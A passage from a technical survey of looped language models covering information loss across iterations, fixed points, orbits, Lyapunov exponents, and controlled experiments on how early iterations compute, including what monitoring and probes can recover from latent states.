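This is the data-processing inequality. Processing a signal can destroy information about its source but can't create any. In the formula, h(t) is the whole table of states, with one row per token. A single row can gain information, because attention may bring noise from token 5 to token 6, but the whole table can't.

The same inequality holds from any later iteration onward. If a researcher alters h(2), then h(3) and later states can carry no more information about the change than h(2) did, and no later iteration can recover what an earlier one has lost. Input recall can restore lost details of the prompt but not of the researcher's change, because e contains nothing about it. A first-iteration cache is an exception because it lets later iterations bypass the chain of states.

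The inequality limits how much information a block can keep but doesn't determine how much it does keep. If the block is invertible for a given e, meaning that one can always recover its input from its output, it loses nothing. A contraction can also be invertible, in which case it loses information only because of finite precision. The earlier example, h′ = 0.5h + 1, has its fixed point at 2. Runs started from 0 and 4 are 4/2ᵗ apart after t iterations, but with exact arithmetic one could still recover either starting value as 2 + 2ᵗ(h(t) − 2).

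However, computers round numbers, and many language models run in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits. In bfloat16, the closest values to 2 on either side are 1.9921875 and 2.015625.

| Iteration | Start at 0, as stored | Start at 4, as stored | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.984375 | 2.015625 | 0.03125 |
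| 8 | 1.9921875 | 2 | 0.015625 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.0078125 |

At the eighth iteration the upper run should be at 2.0078125, halfway between two storable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2. The lower run reaches 2 one iteration later. From then on both runs hold the same number, so no layer, probe or later question can reveal which of them began at 0.

Rounding can change a looped model's output in practice. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* compared running Ouro one token at a time with running it in batches, which should give the same result. In bfloat16, the results differed in all 16 test cases, and in two of them the model's top choice for the next token changed. With 32-bit numbers, all 16 cases passed.

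By contrast, the earlier example of an orbit, h′ = 1 − h, alternates between 0 and 1 when it starts at 0, and between 4 and −3 when it starts at 4. The two sequences stay 4 apart, and bfloat16 stores all of these values exactly. Anyone who knows the current state and whether the number of iterations is odd or even can therefore recover the start, however many iterations there have been.

Real blocks work on vectors with thousands of entries, so they can do both at once, shrinking differences in some directions and preserving them in others. The residual stream is some help. Suppose a layer computes x + f(x), and whenever its input changes, f changes by at most a fraction c of that amount, with c below 1. Then for any two inputs x and y

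‖(x + f(x)) − (y + f(y))‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − y‖

so two different states never merge completely. But the function 0.5h + 1 fits this description too, as h + (1 − h/2) with c = 0.5. Even with c = 0.1, the formula guarantees only that a difference keeps about a millionth of its size over Huginn's 128 layer runs in the loop. A residual stream makes it easy for the block to preserve an old result, but the updates can still wear it away.

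Some designs deliberately remove part of the state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deletes the component of the state in the direction of the input before adding the input again, so that every iteration receives the input at equal strength. This loses the information in that component, even with exact arithmetic.

### Path independence

Many researchers want a loop to reach the same final state wherever it starts, a property called path independence. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied it in equilibrium models, which apply a function repeatedly until the state stops changing. The more path-independent models did better on problems harder than those in their training, which take more iterations to solve. Changes that promoted path independence improved performance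 on these problems, and changes that penalized it made performance worse, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. Earlier in 2022, Bansal and colleagues had pursued a similar goal. They designed recurrent networks to extrapolate to harder problems without "overthinking", which happens when extra iterations spoil a right answer.

Forgetting plausibly helps by keeping the loop stable over the extra iterations and letting it recover from a bad intermediate result. The language models loosely fit this pattern. Huginn's GSM8K accuracy stays flat above 16 iterations. The reasoning version of Ouro 2.6B, trained with four iterations, scored 76.44 percent on the science and math problems of OlympiadBench with four iterations, 57.63 percent with seven and 39.26 percent with eight. But the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be strong evidence.

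The process that corrects mistakes also erases the record of how the model got to its answer. If a loop reaches the same end state with or without a wrong turn at iteration 3, the wrong turn can't be detected from the end state. Huang and colleagues write that near a fixed point "the endpoint can stand in for the full trajectory". They trained a small network to predict the loop's final state for a prompt directly from the prelude's output, then ran the real block once on the prediction. This made prompt processing up to 1.79 times faster and lowered the average benchmark score by only 1.0 to 4.5 points. A model that continues from such a state works almost as well as if it had looped over the prompt, but most of those iterations never took place, so any description it gave of them would be fabricated.

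The conflict is only partial. Path independence concerns the state a loop reaches after enough iterations, and a model with two or four iterations may never get that far. Separate caches may also let later tokens read early iterations that have left no trace in the final state. And a loop that seems to settle can still carry a trace of its first iteration. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Prairie, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Parcae, whose states converge. Switching to the final-iteration cache changed the end states by at most 1.69 percent in the two smaller Parcae models, but by up to 177.5 percent in the two larger ones. In the largest model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.8 to about 17,000.

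Prairie and colleagues traced the damage to the first layer of the first iteration. Perplexity returned to 10.8 when they kept the original keys and values for that layer in that iteration and used the final iteration's for everything else. A disturbance in iteration 1 had therefore persisted to iteration 8. In a strict contraction it should have faded, though small remnants might also have built up from one token to the next. The disturbance was nearly the same for every token, which suggests a general shift in the states. It carried no record of a particular intermediate result, but it does show that a converging loop can retain some effect of its early iterations.

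### Telling one iteration from another

To report what happened in iteration 2, a model would presumably need some way to tell iteration 2 from iteration 5. The original Universal Transformer adds a step encoding to the state, a vector that depends on the iteration number. Huginn and Ouro have no step encoding. In their update, h(t+1) = F(h(t), e), the block F does not take t as an input, so it computes the same output from the same state and context at any iteration. Any information about the iteration number has to come from the states themselves.

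The two toy functions show how well a state can identify its iteration. For 0.5h + 1 started from 0, the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on each identify their iteration until iteration 9, when rounding makes the state 2 and it stops changing. This works only if the start is known, because a run that starts at 1 reaches 1.5 at iteration 1 instead of iteration 2. For 1 − h started from 0, the state only distinguishes odd iterations from even ones. A block could also learn to keep a counter in one entry of the state and add 1 each time. But two runs whose counters start at different values never converge, so a block with such a counter can't be a contraction. A fully path-independent model has no counter in its end state.

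Ouro's states differ recognizably from one iteration to the next. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict from the state whether the model's answer would be correct, and a probe trained on iteration 1 transferred poorly to iteration 4. In Huginn, the same kind of probe transferred to iteration 4 with no measurable drop in performance. When each iteration has its own cache, the keys and values at earlier tokens also change with the iteration, which is another possible clue to the iteration number. None of this shows that Ouro's block uses these differences to track the iteration number.

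Ouro's exit gate uses only h(t) to determine whether to stop. In the last stage of training, Zhu and colleagues gave it a target that depends on whether the latest iteration reduced the prediction error by more than a small threshold. The gate doesn't receive the previous state or the previous error. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, it still beat a fixed number of iterations for all tokens at the same average compute. The state evidently contains some sign of how far the computation has progressed, but that sign could simply be the apparent confidence of the current prediction.

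Without a usable count, a looped model can run past the answer, as Shapiro's does. Its state moves one name along the chain per iteration, and when the loop runs longer than the question requires, it goes past Kai to the next name. The state encodes a place in the chain, but evidently nothing that makes the block stop after three steps. Shapiro set the number of iterations by hand in his main experiments, and later got a negative result when he trained a separate component to choose it.

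Designers can also supply part of the missing signal by treating the first iteration differently from the others. In Shapiro's model, the step that mixes in the prelude's output is active only from iteration 2 onward. Fu and colleagues switch on an extra set of small weight adjustments at the same point, because they found that the first iteration already predicts about 73 percent of next tokens correctly and the later ones mainly have to repair the rest. Neither design gives the block a signal that distinguishes iteration 2 from iteration 3.

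## Fixed points, orbits and drift in trained models

A block that receives no iteration number can distinguish iteration 5 from iteration 50 only if the states at those two points differ. In most of the looped models that Blayney and colleagues examined, they barely do. The researchers ran four models for 128 iterations on 256 GSM8K problems, each with its worked solution attached. They measured how far every layer's output was from the output of the same layer in the last iteration:

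d(ℓ, t) = ‖h(ℓ, t) − h(ℓ, 128)‖

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ of the shared block in iteration t. The distance fell quickly and stayed low in Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and the largest Parcae model. Ouro 1.4B drifted throughout and never reached a fixed point.

The distance is zero at iteration 128 by construction, so the measure mainly shows how early the states get close to their final values. In Ouro, too, the change from one iteration to the next shrank to a low level, but small steps can add up, so they don't prove that the states have settled. For example, a number that grows by 1/t at iteration t never settles, even though its steps are smaller than 0.01 after iteration 100. It grows by about 3.4 between iterations 4 and 128 and by another 2 before iteration 1,000.

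Running 128 iterations takes Ouro much further outside its training range than it takes Huginn. The training method may also matter. Huang and colleagues trained looped models with exactly five iterations and then ran them for 64. The extra iterations raised perplexity by more than 25 percent in models trained with the gradient flowing through all five iterations, but by at most 2 percent when it flowed through only the last two. A plausible reason is that a full gradient lets the block learn five different steps in sequence, while a truncated one rewards a step that improves whatever state comes in.

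Even in Huginn, the tokens of a text don't all settle at the same iteration. Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2 percent per iteration, and found that later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. In one harmful request that Geiping and colleagues examined, the words "really wronged" converged most slowly, and three identical dots behaved differently from one another.

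### A cycle within each iteration

A settled loop still computes something in every iteration. The proof by Blayney and colleagues that each layer reaches its own fixed point takes only a few lines. Suppose the block consists of layers B₁, B₂ and B₃ and has reached a fixed point x:

x = B₃(B₂(B₁(x)))

Apply B₁ to both sides and write y for B₁(x), the output of the first layer:

y = B₁(B₃(B₂(y)))

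So y also returns to itself after one full pass through the loop, and the same argument applies to the next layer. For example, suppose the first of two layers adds 3 and the second halves the result. The fixed point at the end of the block is 3, and the value after the first layer is 6. Recording the state after every layer gives 3, 6, 3, 6 and so on, while recording it once per iteration, at the end of the block, gives 3 every time.

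Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic trajectory. The cycle runs through the layers within each iteration, not across iterations, so it contains no information about the iteration number. A value of 6 means only that the first layer has just run. Layer 1 receives the last layer's output, but that vector is the same at iteration 40 as at iteration 39.

Attention settles along with the states. For any layer, the researchers prove a bound that, with the best known constant for softmax, comes to

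change in attention weights ≤ (Bκ/√d) × change in the layer's input

where B is the largest size the input can have, and κ measures the size of the query and key matrices multiplied together. Once the input stops changing, so do the attention weights, and every further iteration reads the same tokens in the same proportions. Over eight iterations, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other iterations. This was true even of Ouro, but its patterns drifted at later iterations.

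Each iteration can also resemble a complete pass through an ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues computed a mixing score for every layer, which is 0 if attention puts all its weight on one token and 1 if it spreads the weight evenly over all available tokens. They then compared how the score changes across the layers of one iteration with how it changes across the layers of an ordinary transformer. The correlation was 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The researchers attribute Huginn's result to its rescaling of the residual stream after every layer.

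Ouro has no coda to convert the final state into a next-word prediction, so each iteration ends with a state already close to one. The next iteration receives this state in full, but its early layers change it into something else. When the researchers decoded the state directly into words after each layer, accuracy within the later iterations first fell and then recovered.

### Why input recall helps a loop settle

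To separate the effects of design from those of training, Blayney and colleagues also built 12-layer models with random weights, using several designs that differed in where they normalize the residual stream. No design was stable without input recall. Most reached a fixed point when it was added, but Ouro's style of normalization remained unstable.

A simplified formula partly explains this. It splits the update into a linear part and a remainder R:

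x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

In this formula, x is the state, e is the input, and A and B are matrices. A carries the old state over directly. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In the long run, repeated multiplication by A shrinks a difference between states if the radius is below 1 and enlarges it if the radius is above 1. Without recall, A is the identity matrix and its radius is 1, so multiplying by A leaves old differences unchanged. With recall, a learned matrix combines the state and the input. Blayney and colleagues prove that the usual random starting values for this matrix push the radius below 1 in large models. For the common Xavier initialization, their formula gives a radius of about 0.82.

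Training kept the spectral radius low, at 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama and at 0.45 and 0.52 in retrofitted versions of TinyLlama and OLMo-2. It was 0.24 in Huginn, but the researchers warn that the formula doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro, which both normalize the residual stream. Even in the retrofitted models, R also depends on the old state, so a radius of 0.48 doesn't mean that every trace of an earlier iteration halves with each new iteration.

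A spectral radius below 1 also does not guarantee that the difference between two runs shrinks at every step. Suppose the difference has two components (a, b), and each iteration turns it into (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b). The spectral radius is 0.5, but a difference of (0, 1) first becomes (2, 0.5), about twice as long, and shrinks only after that. After ten iterations, about 4 percent of the original length remains.

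Blayney and colleagues then tested the carryover by replacing A with a single number ρ between 0.25 and 1 in 140-million-parameter Parcae models, trained with at most 16 iterations. With ρ = 1, the states kept growing and perplexity rose when the loop ran longer than in training. With ρ = 0.25, both remained steady, and the attention patterns after 128 iterations still matched those at 16. The 0.25 setting also discards old states fastest. Less than half a percent of a state survives four iterations by direct carryover, so anything else that lasts must pass through the block's layers.

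### Orbits and sliders in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues tracked the states of individual tokens in Huginn and projected them onto the six directions in which the states varied most. Many states moved to a fixed point, but in a math problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state at the token "3" soon began to orbit. Orbits also appeared at words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of a response.

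Other tokens drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call these sliders and suggest that the model could use one to count its iterations. They also suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic, since ordinary transformers trained on some arithmetic tasks also develop periodic patterns. These are guesses from a handful of plots, and in the paper they did not alter an orbit or a slider to see whether the answer changed.

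A slider would provide the kind of clue that Huginn's design otherwise lacks, so Blayney and colleagues looked for sliders. They ran Huginn for 128 iterations on the whole GSM8K test set and used an algorithm to classify each token as a fixed point, orbit, slider or unknown.

| Text before each problem | Tokens that did not settle | Problems with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
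| Short instruction about math | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of Huginn's persona | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding in place of the persona description | 0.05% | 0.83% |

The long persona description that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots produced the most orbits. Padding of the same length produced far fewer, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Retrofitted Llama had almost none under any prompt. In the Huginn problem with the largest orbit, the attention patterns were still much the same in each iteration.

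The percentages depend on a loose definition of "settled". The algorithm counted a token as a fixed point if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the final state in 90 percent of the iterations. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.95 differ by about 32 percent of that length, so a token could circle within that range and still count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and say the exact percentages vary considerably with them, although orbits were rare under every setting they tried. Their data rule out frequent large orbits, but not a smaller, regular motion that encodes the iteration number.

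### Lyapunov exponents

Plots of distance can't always distinguish a loop that converges slowly from one that never will. A Lyapunov exponent measures what happens to the gap between two nearby runs. If the runs start a tiny distance δ(0) apart, then after t iterations

‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ · exp(λt)

The gap shrinks if λ is negative and grows if it is positive. For the contraction h/2 + 1, λ is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. For the alternating function 1 − h, λ is 0 because the gap stays the same.

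A system whose state has thousands of entries has as many Lyapunov exponents, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) gives the values 0.906, 0 and −14.573 for the Lorenz system, a classic chaotic system with three variables. Gaps between nearby runs grow in one direction and shrink strongly in another. To estimate the largest exponent, one can run a system twice from almost the same start and track the gap. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), which concerns models that receive their own output as input, uses "chaos" for a positive largest exponent with no period found. It notes that the growth of small gaps is not enough on its own to show chaos. Repeatedly applying the function 2h, for instance, also separates nearby runs, but only because every starting value except 0 goes to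 infinity.

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* reports these spectra for two looped models. Ouro 1.4B was mildly chaotic over the measured run, which rules out convergence there, while Huginn converged in every dimension. In both models, some layers strongly enlarge the gaps between nearby states and others shrink them, and the two effects nearly cancel. This cancellation is spread over 25 sublayers in Ouro, while in Huginn it occurs between the step that mixes in the input and the first layer of the block. Eight checkpoints from Huginn's training show that it became convergent early and remained so.

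A negative Lyapunov exponent means that nearby runs converge, but their states may keep changing. For example, starting from 3, a loop that applies h′ = −2h/(1 + |h|) gives −1.5, 1.2, −1.09, 1.04 and approaches an alternation between 1 and −1. It approaches the same alternation from 0.5. Its exponent is ln 0.5, the same as for the contraction that settles at 2. The Huginn result is therefore compatible with attracting orbits, and the evidence that most Huginn tokens stop moving comes from the distance measurements.

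*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added noise to Ouro's hidden states and ran the model for six iterations. Small disturbances shrank only in iterations 1 to 4, the range in which Ouro had been trained, and larger ones did not shrink. On a similarity score that gives the undisturbed run 1.00, Ouro 1.4B fell from 0.74 at the smallest noise level to 0.02 at a level 32 times higher. Huginn's score stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 as the noise grew from 4 to 50. Over that range, the strength of the noise evidently made little difference, but Huginn did not fully return to its undisturbed course. Lyapunov exponents describe only tiny gaps between runs, so a loop with negative exponents can still end up in a different state after a large disturbance.

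### When convergence is useful

A loop that settles to the same state for every prompt would be stable but useless. For example, iterating h/2 + 1 always ends at 2, while iterating h/2 + e ends at 2e, which depends on the input e. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves theorems about this difference for looped networks in general.

Without recall, the fixed points are the solutions of F(h) = h. This is a system with as many equations as unknowns, and its solutions are normally isolated points. Labovich proves that for almost all choices of weights, a network has only countably many fixed points, or finitely many if normalization keeps the states within bounds. The prompt enters only as the starting state, so all it can do is determine which of these ready-made points the loop reaches. With recall, an attracting fixed point h* moves smoothly as the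 input changes:

dh*/de = (I − ∂F/∂h)⁻¹ ∂F/∂e

For h/2 + e, this gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, as it should.

The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because prompts made of tokens are also countable, so in principle each could have its own isolated fixed point. Labovich's argument about training is stronger. Near an attracting fixed point, the influence of the starting state on the final state shrinks exponentially, and so does the gradient that could teach the network how its result should depend on the prompt. If the fixed point repels nearby states, the loop doesn't reach it in practice. In the borderline case, the loop converges very slowly. Recall preserves the influence of the prompt but not that of intermediate results.

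Labovich tested the theory on single-layer looped transformers trained on chess puzzles, sudoku and prefix sums (running totals over a string of bits). The prefix-sum models were trained on 32 bits and tested on 512, where every model without recall scored zero. On difficult problems in all three tasks, the best model with recall beat the best without it. Normalizing the loop's output added another 13 points in sudoku and 4.5 in chess. A variant that carried the old state forward on an unbroken residual path, without this normalization, did worse than the usual form of recall at low and medium learning rates. The unbroken path made the loop harder to stabilize in these experiments, although it would be the simplest way to keep earlier results.

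Labovich treats the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They are also local, so they describe what happens near a fixed point but do not guarantee that the loop gets near it.

Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, studied the effect of normalization inside the block in a small variant of Parcae. In each iteration, the model multiplies the old state by a fraction *a*, called the carry, and adds the block's output. LayerNorm rescales the state to a standard size before the block processes it. Because of this rescaling, the block becomes less sensitive to changes in the state at the fixed point as the carry grows.

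A simplified version shows why. Let the update be h′ = a·h + G(h/‖h‖), so that the block receives only the direction of h. At a fixed point, h = G/(1 − a), which means that the state gets longer as a approaches 1. A given disturbance then turns a longer vector by a smaller angle, and the block's response to it shrinks in proportion to 1 − a. If the block alone would multiply a small gap by k when a = 0, then with the carry the factor becomes

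a + (1 − a)k

With k = 0.5 and a = 0.98, the factor is 0.99, and the loop still converges. Without the rescaling, the factor would be 0.98 + 0.5 = 1.48, and the gap would grow at every iteration. LayerNorm thus works as a kind of automatic gain control, reducing the amplification when the signal gets stronger.

But the loop with a factor of 0.99 converges very slowly. After 32 iterations, a gap is still about 72 percent of its original size, compared with 0.01 percent when a = 0.5 and the factor is 0.75. A model can therefore have a stable fixed point and still carry a strong trace of iteration 1 through its whole run. Buehlmaier also found that the safety margin narrowed as the carry approached 1. In the actual models, the gain control also did not guarantee contraction. Some disturbances grew for an iteration before they faded, and some models with random initial weights didn't settle in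 the time allowed.

Buehlmaier also tested whether a model needs the carry to retain information across iterations. On a copying task with several hops and a fixed number of iterations, models learned equally well with the carry frozen at 0.5, 0.02 or 0, because the block's own output could pass on everything a later iteration needed. When training varied the number of iterations, a carry of 0.5 still worked, but 0.02 and 0 did not. A plausible reason is that the model then has to hold an answer it reaches early until the loop stops, and a carry makes that easy. These models had states of at most 32 numbers, so the result may not extend to a model like Huginn.

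### Models designed to converge

Some developers build the fixed point into the model. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad introduced Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* (2026). A first network proposes an output for each token, and a second module refines it by solving directly for the fixed point. Training computes the gradient from a formula for the fixed point, so it doesn't need to store the steps that led there. A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4 percent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard sudokus.

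After training, the first network's proposal was already so close to the fixed point that the solver could be removed with little loss. The paper calls this equilibrium internalization. As with the network that Huang and colleagues trained to predict a loop's end state, the final state gives little information about how many refinement steps led to it.

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use ordinary iteration instead of a separate solver. Their model shrinks the old state by a factor α before it adds the input again. They prove that the loop is a contraction if α times the block's greatest possible amplification is below 1. Since α is learnable, training can break this condition, but in their experiments the median α stayed close to its small initial value. The loop stops when the state changes by less than a set threshold, so harder puzzles get more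 iterations. With about 7 million parameters, the model outperformed earlier small looped models on sudoku, mazes and several other reasoning tasks.

To suppress oscillation, Movahedi and colleagues use damping. Instead of moving all the way to the block's output F(h), the loop moves only part of the way:

h′ = ηF(h) + (1 − η)h

If progress stalls, the software lowers η. This can erase earlier states, as the alternating function F(h) = 1 − h shows. Without damping, the loop preserves the distance between any two starting values. With η = 0.5, it reaches 0.5 in one step from any starting value, so the starting value cannot be recovered from the state. The stopping rule has a similar effect. The loop halts when two successive states are almost the same, and although the software counts the iterations, the state need not record that number.

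*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* describes STARS, a training method that penalizes a large spectral radius of the whole loop and varies the number of iterations. The paper finds that existing designs trade off a loop's stability against its effectiveness. Movahedi and colleagues also point out that too strong a contraction limits what a model can compute.

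### What each kind of loop retains

The measurements above describe how states move but don't test what information a model can later use. The conclusions here about a record of earlier processing are therefore inferred from the mathematics.

A fixed point contains the result of the iterations but no information about how the model reached it, so it can't reveal a mistake that the model corrected along the way. It can still contain intermediate results. If a model computes 3 × 4 + 5, the settled state may hold the 12 as well as the 17, because the prompt determines both, but it has no record of which iteration first produced the 12.

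The final state can retain some information about its route when a prompt has several attracting fixed points. Iterating 2h/(1 + |h|) converges to 1 from any positive start and to −1 from any negative one, so the final value preserves the sign of the start. With n such fixed points, the state can retain up to log₂ n bits about its route. A state vector with thousands of entries could have an enormous number of them, and a model could in principle use them to store information that an early iteration sets and later ones preserve. This kind of memory would conflict with path independence, which Huginn's developers sought.

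An attracting orbit retains its phase as well as the outcome. The function −2h/(1 + |h|) ends up alternating between 1 and −1 from any start except 0. After an even number of iterations, a positive value means the start was positive, but everything else about the start has faded. An orbit with period p has p possible phases, so the phase holds at most log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for this function and 3 bits for a period of 8. The model would also need to know the iteration number to interpret the phase, since a run that started at 3 and has looped ten times ends at nearly the same value as one that started at −3 and has looped eleven times. If Huginn's large orbits are of this kind, they can't hold much information, because few of its tokens have one.

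Chaos is different because it can preserve every difference and still make it unreadable. Consider a state of two numbers between 0 and 1 with the update

x′ = 2x + y, y′ = x + y

where the loop drops any whole-number part of the results. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.96. Two starts that differ by a millionth are about as far apart as the range allows after some 14 iterations. Nothing is lost in exact arithmetic, since x = x′ − y′ and y = 2y′ − x′ (again without whole-number parts) reverse each step. But starts that were close together now have unrelated states, so a simple probe would find nothing, and a later layer would have to undo the scrambling to use the information. Rounding errors grow at the same rate. With an initial error of 1/256, the start becomes unrecoverable after about six iterations. A model like Ouro may also shrink gaps in some directions while it enlarges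 them in others, and whatever lies in the shrinking directions can disappear as it does near a fixed point.

In normal use, though, Ouro stops after four iterations. With a hypothetical largest exponent of 0.05, a small gap would grow by only about 22 percent over those iterations, far too little to scramble the state. What remains of the first state in the fourth depends mostly on what the 24 layers overwrite on each pass, which a measurement at iteration 128 can't reveal.

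## Controlled training experiments on what early iterations compute

On ordinary text, nobody knows what a looped model should have computed by iteration 2, so its early states are hard to judge. Several research groups have therefore trained small looped models on artificial tasks where they know the correct result of every step. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained about 170 such models, with up to 25 million parameters, to find out whether each iteration carries out the next step of a longer calculation, or whether the loop finds its answer early and later iterations add nothing.

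### Measurements that miss the early iterations

Researchers often study a loop by skipping an iteration and checking whether the output gets worse, or by comparing the circuits that different iterations use. They also build attribution graphs, which trace how much each internal feature contributed to the output. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the loop has reached a fixed point, none of these methods can provide any information about what the model did before that point.

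The proof is short. Let G(h) = F(h, e) be the block with the input held fixed, and suppose the state reaches a fixed point h* at iteration τ*. Then

G(h*) = h*, G(G(h*)) = h*, and so on

Once the state reaches the fixed point h*, each remaining iteration applies the same function to the same state, so the loop still ends at h* if it skips some of them. The Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output number responds to each input number, is also the same for each of these iterations, and so is any attribution graph.

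Looking only at late iterations doesn't show how many iterations a loop needed to reach its answer. For example, in bfloat16, a loop that computes h/2 + 1, starting from 0, reaches 2 at iteration 9. A loop that returns 2 for any input reaches it at iteration 1. From iteration 10 to 32, both loops stay at 2, skipping an iteration harms neither, and neither changes its behavior from one iteration to the next.

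Real loops only come close to a fixed point. But if each iteration barely changes the state and the block shrinks differences between states, the differences these methods could detect are tiny too. Blayney and colleagues found such near-fixed points in several trained language models, so those models have this problem. Loops whose state still changes substantially between iterations, such as Ouro's, do not.

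Zhang and colleagues also trained 64 models to see how much this matters in practice. One task was to report, at every digit of a binary string, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The other was to add 1 to a binary number. The models differed in whether they had input recall, whether they had position encodings, how many iterations they ran and which random seed they used. All 64 were perfect at the lengths they trained on. On longer inputs their scores ranged from 0 to 1, and even models that differed only in their seed ranged from 0.10 to 0.95.

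The usual measurements did not distinguish the good models from the bad ones, and none had a rank correlation above 0.32 with performance on longer inputs. Skipping one iteration left every correct answer unchanged in all 50 models that solved enough examples to test. The similarity between Jacobians of neighboring iterations ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

### When each answer settles

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring when each answer settles. For an input of length n that the model solves, they decode an answer at every position after every iteration. The convergence time τ(n, i) is the first iteration from which the answer at position i no longer changes. The longest convergence time over all positions, τmax(n), shows how the work grows with the length of the input. The numbers in this table are invented:

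| Growth of τmax | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | A shortcut, or polishing an early answer |
| Logarithmic | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Combining neighbors, then groups of four, then of eight |
| Linear | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Working through the input in order |

To check the measure, the researchers trained models on the odd-or-even task but revealed digit i only at iteration i, so the models had to process the digits in order. τmax then grew by 1.00 iteration per digit. In a second check, on models with a fixed number of iterations, τmax should have stayed constant as length increased, but it grew by about 0.4 iterations per digit over the short range of lengths these models could solve.

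The measure also depends on when an outside observer can decode the answer, which may be some time after the model has finished computing it. A linear τ therefore suggests step-by-step computation but doesn't prove it.

### The group word problem

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used group word problems, which amount to keeping track of a shuffled deck. Take three cards in the order a b c and two moves. S swaps the first two cards, and R puts the last card at the front. The input S, R, S, S gives

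S: b a c
R: c b a
S: b c a
S: c b a

The model receives all four moves at the start and must output the arrangement after each one. The order of the moves matters, since R followed by S would give a c b instead of c b a.

A model could go through the moves one by one, or it could merge them in pairs. S followed by R reverses the cards, and S followed by S does nothing, so the merged moves give c b a, the correct final arrangement. With 32 moves, merging takes about five rounds instead of 32 steps.

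The groups in the experiments differ in size and difficulty. S₄ contains all 24 rearrangements of four objects, and S₅ contains all 120 rearrangements of five. A₅ is the half of S₅ that can be made with an even number of swaps. Z₆₀ is the numbers 0 to 59 with addition that wraps around, and the order in which they are added doesn't matter.

Networks of fixed depth can solve Z₆₀ and S₄ by shortcuts. For A₅ and S₅, no such shortcut exists unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), this limit means that a shallow circuit does no better on random A₅ inputs than guessing one of the 60 elements at random. On S₅, it can compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which improves its odds from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60.

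### A frontier that moves with each iteration

Zhang and colleagues' models used neither shortcuts nor merging on S₄ and A₅. In every model that learned the task, the correct answers formed an unbroken run starting at the first move, and each iteration lengthened the run by about the same number of positions, v. Zhang and colleagues call the end of this run the computation frontier.

A model trained on S₅ with as many iterations as moves is an especially clear case. On 32 moves, it got 13 percent of positions right after 4 iterations, 26 percent after 8, 51 percent after 16, 78 percent after 24 and 99 percent after 32. A model that solves exactly one move per iteration would score 12.5, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.

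The speed v depends on how many iterations the model gets in training. If it has T iterations for n moves, it has to solve n/T moves per iteration to finish, and it learns to do about that:

v ≈ n/T

| Iterations for n moves | Speed needed, n/T | Measured v, S₄ | Measured v, A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

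Zhang and colleagues call this the budget law. Across 23 models, v scaled as the needed speed to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. The law has limits, since the A₅ models couldn't keep up with the highest demand, and models on the odd-or-even task never went slower than 1 to 1.5 digits per iteration, however much time they had. The researchers don't claim that training picks the slowest method that is fast enough, because they haven't shown that faster methods were equally easy to learn.

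Frontier speed at lengths seen in training predicted which models would handle longer inputs. Among 16 S₄ models that differed only in their seed, the rank correlation was 0.87. The correlation was −0.02 for similarity between neighboring states and 0.31 for a path-independence score, although Anil and colleagues had linked path independence to success on harder problems. The older measures were somewhat predictive among 16 A₅ models, where similarity had a correlation of −0.77. But similarity mainly separated models that were still computing from ones that had failed to learn the task.

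Only 8 of 22 models learned A₅ from scratch, and none learned S₅ under the standard curriculum. When Zhang and colleagues began by training the models to combine just two S₅ permutations, all ten learned the task. The obstacle was evidently the size of S₅'s 120 × 120 multiplication table rather than its complexity class, which A₅ shares.

### Each result feeds the next

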